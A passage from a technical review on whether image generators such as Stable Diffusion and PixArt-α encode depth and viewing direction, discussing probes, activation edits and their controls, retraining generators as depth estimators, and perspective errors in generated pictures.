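The study used only eight test scenes, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between 8 and 63 degrees is too large to be explained by the small number of scenes. However, the study tests viewing direction, and a network could represent direction well without representing distance well.

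### A matching test for depth

A similar test for depth would change an object's distance while keeping its position and size in the picture fixed. Suppose a sphere hangs at the height of the camera, 1.5 metres above the floor, with a light directly overhead. At that height, its centre stays on the horizon line at any distance. If its real diameter grows in proportion to its distance, its apparent size stays the same too. With a focal length of 500 pixels:

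| Distance | Real diameter | Apparent diameter | Shadow's distance below the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 20 cm | 50 pixels | 375 pixels |
| 3 m | 30 cm | 50 pixels | 250 pixels |
| 4 m | 40 cm | 50 pixels | 188 pixels |
| 6 m | 60 cm | 50 pixels | 125 pixels |

The rest of the room has to stay the same size. If the room, the furniture and the camera's height all grew in proportion to the distance, the picture would not change, and no network could detect the difference.

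The probe would read only the activations inside the sphere. The pixels there look almost identical at every distance, so the network would have to bring in information about distance from elsewhere in the picture. A probe on the sphere's pixels should perform at chance. The VAE's encoder also mixes information between positions, so a probe on the latent might do better than chance, and researchers would have to measure this baseline.

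In this simple version, the shadow's position alone gives the distance. Researchers would need to vary the camera height, the lighting and the furniture, and train a competing predictor on measured shadows and object positions. They could train both this predictor and the linear probe on distances from 2 to 4 metres and test them at 5 and 6 metres. If the competing predictor failed there and the probe did not, the generator's activations would contain more information about distance than those measurements do. If the probe failed too, researchers should repeat the test with inverse and log depth as labels before drawing a conclusion.

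A simpler experiment can show which cues a depth readout follows. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) pasted cars into street photographs and tested how MonoDepth, a depth estimator, responded. In one set, they changed both the car's size and its vertical position in the picture, as if it were moving away. In the other two sets, they changed only the size or only the position. MonoDepth's distance estimates were about right when both changed and slightly too large when only the position changed. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same. Researchers could run the same pictures through an image generator and examine the probe's output.

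In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tested models on rendered scenes and photographs in which apparent size and vertical position conflicted with true depth. The models' answers shifted toward the misleading cues, but even when a model answered wrongly, a probe could recover the correct depth order of two objects from their activations. This is some evidence that a similar test could succeed on image generators.

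The choice of object also matters. A chair moved three times as far away must be three times as large to keep its apparent size, and a network that has learned the usual size of chairs may represent it as nearer than it is. Spheres and plain blocks avoid this conflict because they have no usual size.

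## Editing activations to test whether the generator uses depth

A probe that passes all these controls shows that the activations contain depth, but later layers may not use it. In the room from the first section, the activations were (2, 2) at the lamp, (1, 1) at the chair and (3, 1) at the wall, and a probe with weights of 1 and −2 recovered all three distances. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of the two numbers. The sum is 4 at both the lamp and the wall, so that layer's output is the same for the nearest object and the farthest one, even though the probe gives them different distances.

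Researchers test whether the generator uses depth by changing the activations during generation. An edit is evidence of use only if the picture changes to match the new depth, because the edit can also change the picture in other ways. For example, the earlier edit from (2, 2) to (2.2, 1.6) made the probe read two metres at the lamp. It also lowers the sum from 4 to 3.8, so the next layer's output changes even though that layer doesn't use depth.

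### Kinds of edit

| Edit | What researchers do | What would count as use |
|---|---|---|
| Following the gradient | Adjust the activations until the probe reads a requested depth map | The finished picture has the requested layout |
| Removal (ablation) | Delete all variation along the probe's direction | Sizes, overlaps and perspective stop fitting together, while the objects stay recognizable |
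| Writing a value | Set the depth direction to the value for another distance | The object appears at that distance |

To remove a direction, researchers subtract the part of each activation vector h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The lamp's activations become (2.4, 1.2), the chair's (1.2, 0.6) and the wall's (2.8, 1.4), and the probe outputs 3 metres for all three. Many researchers set the removed part to its average instead of zero, which keeps the activations closer to their usual range. The probe would then output 2.33 metres for all three objects, which is their average depth.

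Different edits can make the probe read the same depth. Moving the lamp's activations along the probe's weights until the probe reads four metres gives (2.6, 0.8). Copying the wall's activations gives (3, 1), which the probe also reads as four metres. Only the second pair occurs in this layer. An edit along the probe's weights can therefore produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

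A written value also gives a numerical prediction. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the floor, a chair 0.9 metres tall has these positions in the picture:

| Requested distance | Height of the chair | Its base, below the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 225 pixels | 375 pixels |
| 3 m | 150 pixels | 250 pixels |
| 4 m | 113 pixels | 188 pixels |

If the chair only becomes blurred or pale, the edit has changed something associated with distance but not the distance itself.

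### Why the probe cannot score the edit

In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) removed the depth direction from a transformer that classifies pictures. At layer 5, the probe's average error on NYUv2 photographs rose from 0.88 to 2.29 metres. Removing random directions left it at 0.87 metres.

This result follows from the arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. After the removal, the weighted sum is zero at every position, so the probe always predicts its constant. A random direction in 768 dimensions barely overlaps with the probe's, so removing it hardly changes the probe's predictions. A probe for any other property would give the same pattern, whether or not the network used that property. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows the direction matters to the probe, not that the model uses depth to classify. To test that, researchers would have to measure how removing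 the direction changes the model's classifications.

A second experiment better shows how long an edit lasts. Sanghavi took pairs of pictures with very different depths, swapped only the depth component at one layer, and ran the depth probes on later layers. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2. Sanghavi concludes that later layers partly recompute depth from the rest of the activations. The later probes may also read somewhat different directions, which would make the effect seem to fade faster than it does. A single edit in an image generator could fade in the same way before it affected the picture, so a failed edit at one layer is weak evidence that the generator doesn't use depth.

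### Controls for an edit

The usual control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. For removal, this control is too weak because activations vary very little along most directions. A fairer control is to remove other directions that together contain as much variance as the depth direction.

Researchers also need to measure how much an edit damages the image overall. Mazur and colleagues tried to correct objects that FLUX.1 made red although the prompt asked for another colour, such as a white stop sign. Suppressing one set of four features cut the share of red objects from 63% to under 1%, but it destroyed the object in 76% of the pictures. This edit would have ranked first on a score that counted only red objects. Tests of depth edits have the same problem, because a depth estimator returns a depth map even for a ruined picture.

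Even a large and specific effect on the picture doesn't show that the generator uses depth. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, suppressed the positions that receive the most attention in Stable Diffusion 3. This changed the pictures about six times as much as suppressing the same number of random positions, but the pictures matched their prompts as well as before. Researchers who edit depth should measure whether the layout changed as intended, separately from how much the picture changed.

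Stronger edits can also do more damage without increasing the intended effect. In one example from *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), doubling the strength of an edit meant to turn a dress red nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture without making the dress match the request better. For its main results, *D-Scope* chose the best strength separately for each case, which probably makes the average effect look larger than it would at a strength fixed in advance. If researchers tune the strength of a depth edit, they should tune the control edits in the same way.

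An edit that follows a depth map needs a further control for the edit's shape. If the requested map contains a near object on the left, the edit pushes the activations there one way and the surrounding activations another. This difference could be enough to make the network draw an object with that outline, whatever direction the activations are pushed in. Researchers can test this by applying the same spatial pattern of pushes along a random direction in activation space. If objects still move, the edit's outline probably explains the result better than depth does.

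Researchers should compute the final score with an estimator that did not supply the probe's labels, or have people judge the pictures. Mazur and colleagues' annotators compared edited and unedited pictures without knowing which edit had been made, and chose from a fixed list of answers. In the experiments with three annotators, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was between 0.71 and 0.80.

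### Viewing direction in PixArt-α

*Beyond the Training Cameras* applies several of these controls to viewing direction rather than depth. Ding edited PixArt-α's activations at block 6, where a plane in activation space tracks the angle from which the camera sees the two spheres. The edits affected only a small square of positions on each sphere. Ding then read the angle from later blocks with linear probes trained on unedited activations.

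| Edit at block 6 | Share of variance in the edited directions | Error at block 7 | Error at the last block | Change in the noise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7° | 7° | 0 |
| Remove the viewing plane | 31% | 37° | 13° | 3.8 |
| Remove six other directions | 34% | 9° | 8° | 14.3 |
| Remove a random plane | 0.2% | 7° | 7° | 0.7 |
| Rotate the viewing plane by 180° | – | 95° | 29° | 2.6 |
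| Same-sized shift in a random plane | – | 27° | 11° | 1.7 |

The third row is the most useful control. Removing the six other directions eliminated slightly more variance than removing the viewing plane and disturbed the network's output almost four times as much, but the viewing angle stayed readable. The damage in the second row is therefore specific to the viewing plane. The random plane alone would have been a poor control because it contained almost no variance.

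Ding concludes that the direction information in later blocks passes largely through this plane. The error at block 7 probably exaggerates this effect, because each transformer block adds its result to the activations it receives, so the probe at block 7 partly reads the same numbers that Ding edited. The error at the last block is better evidence, and the removal raised it only from 7 to 13 degrees. Later blocks seem to recover much of the angle, probably from the positions that Ding did not edit.

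Rotating the plane by 180 degrees should have produced the opposite view in later probes, but the angle read at block 7 was about 90 degrees from both the old view and the new one. By the last block, it had moved back toward the old view. The edit erased the old direction for a few blocks but did not establish a new one.

Ding then tested whether the plane controls the generated picture. Ding ran the denoising process backwards on 16 rendered pictures to find a noisy latent from which PixArt-α would reproduce each one, which worked well for eight. While regenerating those eight, Ding set the plane to a view rotated by 90 or 180 degrees, at blocks 2 to 12 and at every denoising step. Ding measured the resulting view by searching for the most similar render of the same scene, so the score did not depend on the probe.

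The view moved by one or two degrees on average, and by 7 degrees at most. The sizes of the spheres confirm this. A 90-degree rotation should typically have reduced the blue sphere's area relative to the red one's by about 61%, but in the edited pictures this relative area grew by about 7%. The network did respond to the edits, but by changing the spheres' material, the shadows and the ground's texture rather than by moving the camera.

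Ding also tried changing the latent instead of the activations, following the gradient of a probe's error at each step. At high strength, the probe's reading came within 10 degrees of the requested view, but the picture kept its old viewpoint and the spheres changed colour. Scoring the edit with the probe would have made it look like a success.

Ding's explanation is that the code for viewing direction sits at the objects, while the floor, shadows and background determine the view. The gradient fits this explanation, since the spheres covered 5% of the latent but received 42% of the gradient, 14 times as much per unit of area as the floor and background. However, the probe read only the positions on the spheres, so the gradient was bound to concentrate there. The floor positions may also encode viewing direction. Ding's edits did not test this, but training a probe on the floor and then editing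 the whole picture would.

### Why the depth edit in Stable Diffusion worked

Chen and colleagues' edits, by contrast, did change the layout roughly as requested. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Depth, Stable Diffusion | Viewing direction, PixArt-α |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Move the depth map by 90 to 120 pixels | Rotate the view by 90 or 180 degrees |
| Positions edited | The whole picture | A small square on each sphere |
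| Layers edited | All 16 self-attention layers | 11 of 28 blocks |
| Denoising steps edited | The first 3 of 15 | All |
| Starting point | Random noise | A latent computed from the original picture |
| Method | Gradient descent with Adam | Setting the plane's two coordinates |

The difference between the two variables may explain part of the contrast. A depth map gives a separate value for each position, so the network can respond to each value locally. A viewing direction is a single property of the scene, so changing it requires consistent changes to the floor, the shadows and both spheres.

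The number of edited positions is probably more important. Ding's edits changed only the spheres, so the network received conflicting activations, most of which still matched the old view. Chen and colleagues changed the whole map at once in every self-attention layer, which left the network less opportunity to restore the old layout. Ding's starting latent may also have made the view harder to change, because Ding computed it to reproduce the original picture.

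A less favourable explanation is that Chen and colleagues' edits wrote new content into the activations instead of using an existing code for depth. Their use of Adam makes this more likely. Plain gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its weight in the probe, but Adam changes them all by about the same amount. To make the probe read two metres at the lamp, Adam would move the activations from (2, 2) to about (2.33, 1.67), whereas plain gradient descent would move them to (2.2, 1.6). In a layer with 1,280 numbers per position, Adam would also change the many numbers that the probe hardly uses. If the probe's weights are normally distributed, about 36% of the edit's squared length lies outside the probe's direction. Chen and colleagues compared their edited pictures only with unedited ones, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from that 36% or from the outline of the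 edit.

Ding's edits are less open to this objection because they move the activations the way they normally move when the view changes. But those edits failed. The comparison could mean either that the generator uses depth but not the viewing code at the spheres, or that neither code controls the picture and the Stable Diffusion edits worked by drawing new outlines.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing one part of the edit at a time in one generator. They could write the same depth map into the activations by optimizing them with Adam and by changing them only along the depth direction, first at all positions and then only inside one object. If editing only along the depth direction moved objects as well as Adam did, and writing the same pattern along a random direction did not, the generator would very probably be using its depth code. If only Adam worked, the new-content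 explanation would become more likely.

### Editing learned features in diffusion transformers

Most recent work on editing diffusion transformers uses features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers name a direction based on the image patches that activate it most, such as "red", and add it to the activations during generation. None of the studies below reports a depth edit among its main results, so depth edits in these models seem largely untested. But several of the studies' findings affect how researchers should design one.

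Shabalin and colleagues added such directions to chosen areas of the picture in FLUX.1. The edits often produced the expected content, but only if the prompt already suited that content. A direction for anime style worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect with "A person". A depth edit might fail for a similar reason if the prompt describes a close-up and the edit is meant to make the object distant. Shabalin and colleagues edited only the first five of seven steps because editing all seven produced visible artifacts, whereas Ding edited every step.

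Mazur and colleagues also found that the timing of an edit matters. Suppressing the features for "cat" in the first two of four steps removed the cat from 72% of the pictures, but suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it. These features belong to the part of the network that processes the prompt, which has little influence by then.

Another experiment by Mazur and colleagues shows why writing a new value can be harder than removing the old one. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. They had found another feature that seemed to inhibit cat features whenever the prompt mentioned a dog. When they reversed that feature and suppressed the dog features less strongly, a cat appeared in 36% of the pictures. If a generator similarly inhibits alternatives to the current viewpoint, that could explain why Ding's rotation erased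 the old direction without establishing a new one. Ding did not test for such features.

The closest these studies come to scene layout is the left-right position of objects. Mazur and colleagues found features for "left" and "right" in the part of the network that processes the prompt. Reversing the "left" feature mirrored the composition of a picture with a red house on the left and a blue car on the right. They found no clearly interpretable spatial features in the part that processes the image. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because they examined 16 of the 19 double-stream blocks and none of the 38 single-stream blocks, where the depth probes described earlier did better.

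How a network handles position can also depend on details of its design. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small models to draw two objects in a stated arrangement. All of them learned the task almost perfectly. Models given random vectors for the words used one attention component to read the spatial relation and another to read each object's properties. Models given a pretrained text encoder read both from a single text vector. An edit that works in one generator may therefore have no effect in another that draws equally coherent scenes.

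Xu and colleagues' method could provide a reference for depth edits. They generated one picture from the original prompt and another from a prompt that asked for the change, then used the difference between the two sets of activations as the edit. A single learned direction achieved up to 86% of this reference's effect on the edited region. To test depth, researchers could use the difference between activations for a near chair and a far one. If adding that difference doesn't move the chair, the layer or the edited area is probably wrong, and a failed probe edit there isn't evidence about whether the generator uses depth. Xu and colleagues edited only the area inside the object's original outline, which is enough to turn a dress red. A depth edit must also cover the surroundings, because a chair that moves away has to shrink and uncover the floor behind it.

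The image may also respond abruptly to an edit. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) increased the strength of a fixed direction in FLUX.1 and found that the picture kept its old attribute at first, then switched suddenly to the new one. A trained, curved path through activation space gave intermediate results. A depth edit at a single strength could therefore miss a real effect or show only a jump from near to far. Researchers should request several distances and check whether the object's size and position change to match.

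## Making the generator output depth, and checking the geometry of its pictures

Probes and edits both rely on finding depth among a generator's activations, but researchers can also study its output. Some have altered generators to draw depth maps, while others have checked whether pictures from unaltered generators obey the rules of perspective. In 2023, results from the first approach suggested that generators represent geometry well, and results from the second suggested that they often get it wrong, although Anand Bhattad and D. A. Forsyth worked on both.

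### Depth maps from StyleGAN

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN). It learned to produce pictures by competing with a second network trained to distinguish them from photographs. One part of StyleGAN turns random numbers into a style code w, and another part, G, turns w into a picture in a single pass rather than by removing noise in steps.

Bhattad, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, looked for a fixed offset d that works for every picture:

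G(w) = picture

G(w + d) = depth map of the same picture

They ran ZoeDepth, a model that estimates depth from a single image, on generated pictures and adjusted d until StyleGAN's output matched ZoeDepth's maps as closely as possible. They typically used about 2,000 pictures, though about 200 were often enough. The search took less than two minutes on one GPU.

StyleGAN's depth maps differed from ZoeDepth's by 0.102 on average, while those of four versions of other depth estimators differed by 0.124 to 0.139. This comparison favours StyleGAN, because the researchers had fitted d, but not the other estimators, to ZoeDepth's output. They couldn't check StyleGAN's depth maps against measured depth, because that would require the style code of a real photograph, and the codes that existing methods find don't reliably work with d.

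The method's main strength is that it leaves StyleGAN's weights unchanged. The style code has 512 numbers for each layer, so d contains only several thousand numbers, about as many as a large linear probe. A depth estimator could hardly fit into so few numbers, which means StyleGAN's existing layers must do most of the depth computation. However, d also changes the activations in every layer. The layers can evidently compute depth with those changes, but they may not compute it when generating an ordinary picture.

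As a control, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture, and found none. They concluded that StyleGAN can't produce every transformation of a picture. However, StyleGAN builds its pictures with convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, so moving content across a picture is hard whether or not StyleGAN represents depth. A better control would keep everything in place, as a depth map does. For example, researchers could make a map that gives each type of object a random shade of grey, then search for an offset that makes StyleGAN draw it. If this offset were as easy to find as d, the depth result might only show that StyleGAN separates objects.

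### Adding a small number of weights

Researchers have not found a comparable style code in diffusion models. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models: What Do They Know? Do They Know Things?*, therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a layer's weights W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

output = W · a + U · V · a

Training adjusts only U and V. If W is 1,280 by 1,280, it contains 1,638,400 weights. At rank 8, U is 1,280 by 8 and V is 8 by 1,280, so together they contain 20,480 weights. Across all of Stable Diffusion, these matrices add 1.59 million weights, or 0.17%.

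The altered network receives a photograph's latent and the prompt "depth". In a single pass, it outputs the latent of a depth map, which the usual VAE decoder turns into an image. Du and colleagues trained it on ZoeDepth's labels and tested it on photographs from DIODE, which have measured depth. They also added LoRA to DINOv2, together with a linear output layer:

| Model | RMSE (lower is better) | Within a factor of 1.25 |
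|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth, the source of the labels | 0.269 | 47.6% |
| DINOv2 with LoRA | 0.209 | 44.3% |
| Stable Diffusion with LoRA | 0.205 | 44.9% |

These percentages are far below the 97% that current estimators reach on DIODE, probably in part because the evaluation methods differ. Within the table, Stable Diffusion did better than its teacher on one score and worse on the other. It did about as well as DINOv2.

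Du and colleagues also tried GANs and VQGAN, comparing their depth maps with ZoeDepth's. The depth maps from a StyleGAN that generates faces were within a factor of 1.25 of ZoeDepth's for 91% of pixels, compared with 67% for one that generates bedrooms. Yet the researchers judged the bedroom depth maps good and the face depth maps poor. Portrait faces have similar shapes and fill a similar part of the picture, so the depth map of a single average face would probably score well too. The method failed on a version of StyleGAN trained on the varied objects of ImageNet, where only 38% of pixels were within that range.

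The researchers argue that better generators represent depth better. Among three face generators, the depth error fell from 0.182 to 0.153 and then 0.134 as picture quality improved. But the comparison covers only three models, and they differ in design as well as quality.

### Training the whole generator

Ke, Obukhov and colleagues (2023) went further in *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation*, which introduced Marigold. They retrained Stable Diffusion's entire U-Net on rendered scenes with exact depth. *Marigold* (2025), a later paper on the same system, describes the training step. The system encodes a picture and its depth map with the same VAE, adds noise only to the depth latent, and joins the two latents as input to the U-Net, which predicts the noise. To estimate depth for a new picture, the system starts with noise in place of the depth latent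 and removes the noise step by step.

Training Marigold took a couple of days on one graphics processor. Although it learned depth only from rendered scenes, it gave some of the best results of its time on datasets it had not seen. Stable Diffusion's original training on a huge variety of real photographs probably made this possible.

Gabeur and colleagues applied a similar idea to Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. They mixed a small amount of data for tasks such as depth estimation into the generator's original training data and called the result Vision Banana. It draws depth as colour. For a distance d in metres, the software first computes

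f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

and then picks a colour on a fixed path from black to white that passes through several bright colours. A lamp at one metre gets 0.17, a chair at two metres 0.31 and a wall at four metres 0.49, while everything beyond 100 metres shares the last hundredth of the range. Reversing the two steps turns the generated colours back into metres.

All the depth data came from rendered scenes. Across six benchmarks of depth in metres, Vision Banana was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 88% of pixels on average, compared with 82% for the specialist estimator UniK3D and 80% for MoGe-2. On the four of these benchmarks where Depth Anything 3 was also evaluated, Vision Banana averaged 92.9% and Depth Anything 3 91.8%. Vision Banana did not lead on every benchmark; on NYUv2, for example, it reached 94.8% and UniK3D 96.5%.

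Cañada and Garabito made the smaller and larger versions of Iris-Z by retraining all the weights of two FLUX.2 transformers, each on 3 to 4 million pictures with depth maps. Iris-Z processes a picture and its depth map in one sequence, so it can estimate a photograph's depth or generate a new picture together with its depth map. Averaged over the five datasets in the earlier benchmark table, the larger version's relative error was 2.92%, compared with 3.12% for MoGe-3 and 4.10% for Marigold V2.

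An early version, made by training the smaller transformer with LoRA on 200,000 pictures, had an error of 3.83%. Training all the weights on 3.8 million pictures reduced the error to 3.11%, and moving to the larger transformer reduced it to 2.92%. Cañada and Garabito attribute the improvement to scale and write that they changed only the training data and the size of the network. But the first step also replaced LoRA with full training, so we can't tell from it how much the extra pictures helped.

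### Stored depth or a good starting point

Gabeur and colleagues consider their result strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary representations and that training mainly taught it an output format. Cañada and Garabito ask instead whether a model trained only on pictures "could learn the geometry of what it paints". *EagleDepth*, whose estimator started from FLUX.2 and was trained on 536,000 pictures with depth, likewise describes such generators as learning about depth from paired examples. The scores alone can't show which account is right. As El Banani and colleagues point out, a retrained network may do well simply because its original weights were a good starting point.

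The ambiguity grows with the number of weights that training can change and the number of labels it uses:

| Method | Numbers that training adjusts | Labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Offset in StyleGAN | Several thousand | About 200 to 2,000 |
| LoRA in Stable Diffusion | 1.59 million | 250 to 16,000 |
| Iris-Z, smaller version | About 9 billion | About 3.8 million |
| Iris-Z, larger version | About 32 billion | About 3.6 million |

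Gabeur and colleagues argue that their training was light because they used a very low proportion of task data and people still preferred Vision Banana's pictures to Nano Banana Pro's in 53.5% of comparisons. But a low proportion can still be a large amount. If training uses 100 million pictures and one in a thousand comes with depth, that is 100,000 depth maps. The preserved picture quality shows that the model forgot little, but it could still have learned a lot, especially since the original data remained in the training mixture.

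Gabeur and colleagues also note that recent generators can draw pictures resembling depth maps without special training, which supports their view that the ability was already there. But training pictures collected from the web probably include some depth maps, so these generators may have learned to draw them from examples.

A helpful control is to repeat the training from random weights. Du and colleagues did this with LoRA on a random copy of Stable Diffusion's U-Net and got poor maps of surface direction, which shows that the added weights can't do the task alone. But LoRA doesn't change the random weights, so the network had little chance of learning the task from scratch. *VG3R* made a fairer comparison by training all the weights in two copies of a network, and the copy that started from a video generator did far better than the one that started from random weights.

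Even that comparison can't separate stored depth from other useful features. A network that detects edges, recognizes chairs and separates objects from their background has a large advantage in learning depth, even if it has never computed a distance. Training the generator to draw the map of random grey shades described above would help here too. If it learned that map as quickly as depth, its head start would probably come from recognizing objects.

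Starting from a model that doesn't generate pictures tests whether generation gives a special advantage. The results so far suggest it gives little. Du and colleagues found almost no difference between Stable Diffusion and DINOv2. The smaller Iris-Z model and MoGe-3, which started from DINOv2, have nearly identical average errors (3.11% and 3.12%), although their designs and training data also differ. Akarken and colleagues trained the same decoders on activations from FLUX.1 and from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, without retraining either model, and describe the two as comparable.

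Researchers can also vary the number of labels. If a network already computes depth in a usable form, a few hundred labels should be enough to find it, and adding more should help little. If the network learns much of the task from the labels, its score should keep improving. Du and colleagues report such curves for surface direction, which is related to depth. These are the average errors in degrees on DIODE:

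| Labelled pictures | Linear probe | LoRA | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1 | 27.7 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.5 | 22.2 | 25.2 |
| 4,000 | 28.5 | 20.3 | 28.0 |
| 16,000 | 28.2 | 21.3 | 27.4 |

Training on more than 250 pictures barely improved the linear probe. Du and colleagues emphasize that LoRA beats the probe, and suggest that the information is spread through the network, where a probe on one layer can't reach it. But LoRA's advantage grew from 1.4 degrees with 250 pictures to 8.2 degrees with 4,000, so much of it may come from what LoRA learned from the labels. Or LoRA may just need more examples to extract information that was already in the network.

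The curve still shows that the generator had a large head start. Omnidata-v2, the estimator that supplied the labels, learned from more than 12 million labelled examples and had an error of 18.9 degrees. Stable Diffusion came within 1.4 degrees of that after training on 4,000 labelled pictures. Most plausibly, the generator already did much of the necessary processing and training added the rest.

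The three training runs for Iris-Z can't settle this question because even the smallest used 200,000 pictures. A useful curve would start at a few hundred pictures and include the same training on a random network and on DINOv2.

### Checking the pictures themselves

A generator that used accurate depth throughout should draw scenes with correct perspective. In a photograph taken with an ordinary lens, lines that are parallel in the scene and run away from the camera all lead to the same point in the picture, called the vanishing point. If X and Y are a point's horizontal and vertical distances from the camera's line of sight, Z is its depth and f is the focal length in pixels, the point appears at

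x = f · X / Z and y = f · Y / Z

As the depth Z grows along a line pointing straight ahead, both image coordinates shrink toward zero, so every such line leads to the centre of the picture. Shadows follow a similar rule, because the light source, an object's corner and that corner's shadow lie on one line.

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated pictures follow these rules as well as photographs do. They collected 400,000 indoor and 125,000 outdoor photographs, captioned them with other models, and used the captions to generate matching pictures with Kandinsky 3 and other generators.

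Generated pictures often contain telltale pixel patterns unrelated to perspective. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and used it to filter the test pictures. Of the 315,000 generated indoor pictures available for testing, 13,840 went into a set on which the classifier did no better than guessing, and 5,756 went into a set that it misclassified.

They then trained three classifiers without giving them the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, and another only the straight lines in the picture. The third received a perspective field, an estimate of how each part of the picture is oriented relative to the horizon. Across all tests, their AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. On pictures where the pixel classifier performed at about chance, the line classifier reached 0.82 for indoor scenes and the perspective-field classifier 0.84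 for outdoor scenes. On pictures that the pixel classifier got wrong, the best AUC was still 0.82.

The cues also revealed different problems. The line classifier identified 87% of the indoor Stable Diffusion XL pictures in the first kind of test set as generated, and the shadow classifier identified 65%. In one picture that passed the perspective-field test, two chairs cast shadows from different light sources.

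Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators can't reliably reproduce the geometry of real images, but their classifiers learned to tell two groups of pictures apart, and the groups can differ without either containing geometric errors. Generated rooms might contain fewer straight lines, for instance, or more views from a level camera. They found that simple statistics of the geometric cues could separate the groups better than chance, although the full classifiers did better. They also tested the classifiers on 1,000 recent photographs from other sources, which makes it less likely that the classifiers had learned only the peculiarities of the original photo collections.

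Results for other generators suggest the same limitation. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky's pictures also recognized pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not those from DeepFloyd IF. A classifier trained on DeepFloyd's pictures did recognize them. If the Kandinsky-trained classifiers measured violations of perspective in general, they should have worked on DeepFloyd's pictures too. They probably learned a mixture of real perspective errors and other patterns that some generators share.

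These numbers describe the generators of 2023 and don't apply to FLUX.2 or Nano Banana Pro. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion still often draw parallel lines that don't converge correctly, especially in buildings, and presents a method that corrects them using building outlines as a guide. This suggests that the problem lasted beyond 2023, but the paper gives no error rate for the newest systems. To get one, researchers would have to retrain both the pixel filter and the geometric classifiers on current pictures. Measuring directly how far parallel lines miss a common point would be better, because the score wouldn't depend on other features of a generator's pictures.

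Sarkar and colleagues speculated that more data would not solve the problem and that generators need a new structure, perhaps with explicit geometric reasoning. Iris-Z, which generates a picture and its depth together, is a step in that direction. Cañada and Garabito tested how well its pictures match the prompt, how photographic they look and how much people would like them, but they did not test whether the perspective is correct.

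### How readable depth and wrong perspective can coexist

A probe can score well with errors that would ruin a drawing. Take a corridor whose right wall is one metre to the side of the camera. The wall meets the ceiling one metre above the camera and the floor 1.5 metres below it. With a focal length of 500 pixels, the two edges pass through these points, measured from the centre of the picture:

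| | Two metres away | Four metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling edge | 250 right, 250 up | 125 right, 125 up |
| Floor edge | 250 right, 375 down | 125 right, 188 down |

Both edges lead to the centre. Suppose the generator draws the far point of the ceiling edge only 104 pixels up, which is the correct height for a point 4.8 metres away. The ceiling edge then reaches the horizon 36 pixels to the right of the floor edge, so the perspective is wrong. Yet 4.8 metres is within a factor of 1.25 of the true four metres, so the point would count as correct under one of the most common depth scores. Even a 5% error in distance would separate the two edges by 11 pixels at the horizon.

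Perspective also depends on how parts of the picture that are far apart fit together. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that generators fail because accurate lines and shadows require these parts to be closely coordinated. A probe's score averages over positions, so mismatches between them barely affect it. The generator could place each part of the wall at roughly the right distance and still draw its two edges as if they belonged to slightly different walls.

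Some errors don't involve depth. Two chairs may cast shadows that imply different light sources even though the distances to the chairs and the floor are correct. To avoid this mistake, a generator would need a consistent representation of the lighting, which a depth probe can't detect.

Labels from an estimator can also hide inconsistencies. Estimators are trained on real and rendered scenes, in which walls are flat and parallel lines converge correctly in the image. Given a picture with a slightly twisted wall, an estimator may well return the depth of a normal wall. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict the corrected depth, so the researcher sees a coherent scene that the generator didn't draw. The editing experiments also leave open the possibility that the generator contains accurate depth that the layers drawing the lines don't use.

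Researchers could test whether the fault lies in the representation or in the drawing. Across any flat surface, inverse depth changes at a constant rate from pixel to pixel:

1/Z = αx + βy + γ

where α, β and γ are constants for that surface. An unknown scale and shift don't affect this property, so even a probe trained on MiDaS labels could show it. In the faulty corridor, the far end of the wall would have an inverse depth of 0.25 at the floor and 0.21 at the ceiling, while the near end would have 0.5 at both, and no flat surface fits all four values. If the probe's map showed that twist, the representation itself would probably be inconsistent. If the map showed a flat wall, the generator might have represented the wall correctly and drawn it badly, provided that the estimator had not flattened the wall in the labels. Rendered scenes with deliberately twisted walls would give the probe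 labels without that bias. The test also needs a layer with a fine grid, because an error of 36 pixels is only about one position wide where each position covers 32 by 32 pixels.

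## What a successful probe does and does not show

If a probe can read depth from a generator that still draws a corridor wrongly, "represents depth" needs a more precise definition. One theoretical argument implies that a probe can't extract any information about depth that wasn't already in the network's input.

### Information and access

The argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a layer computes its activations a from an input x, then

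I(depth; a) ≤ I(depth; x)

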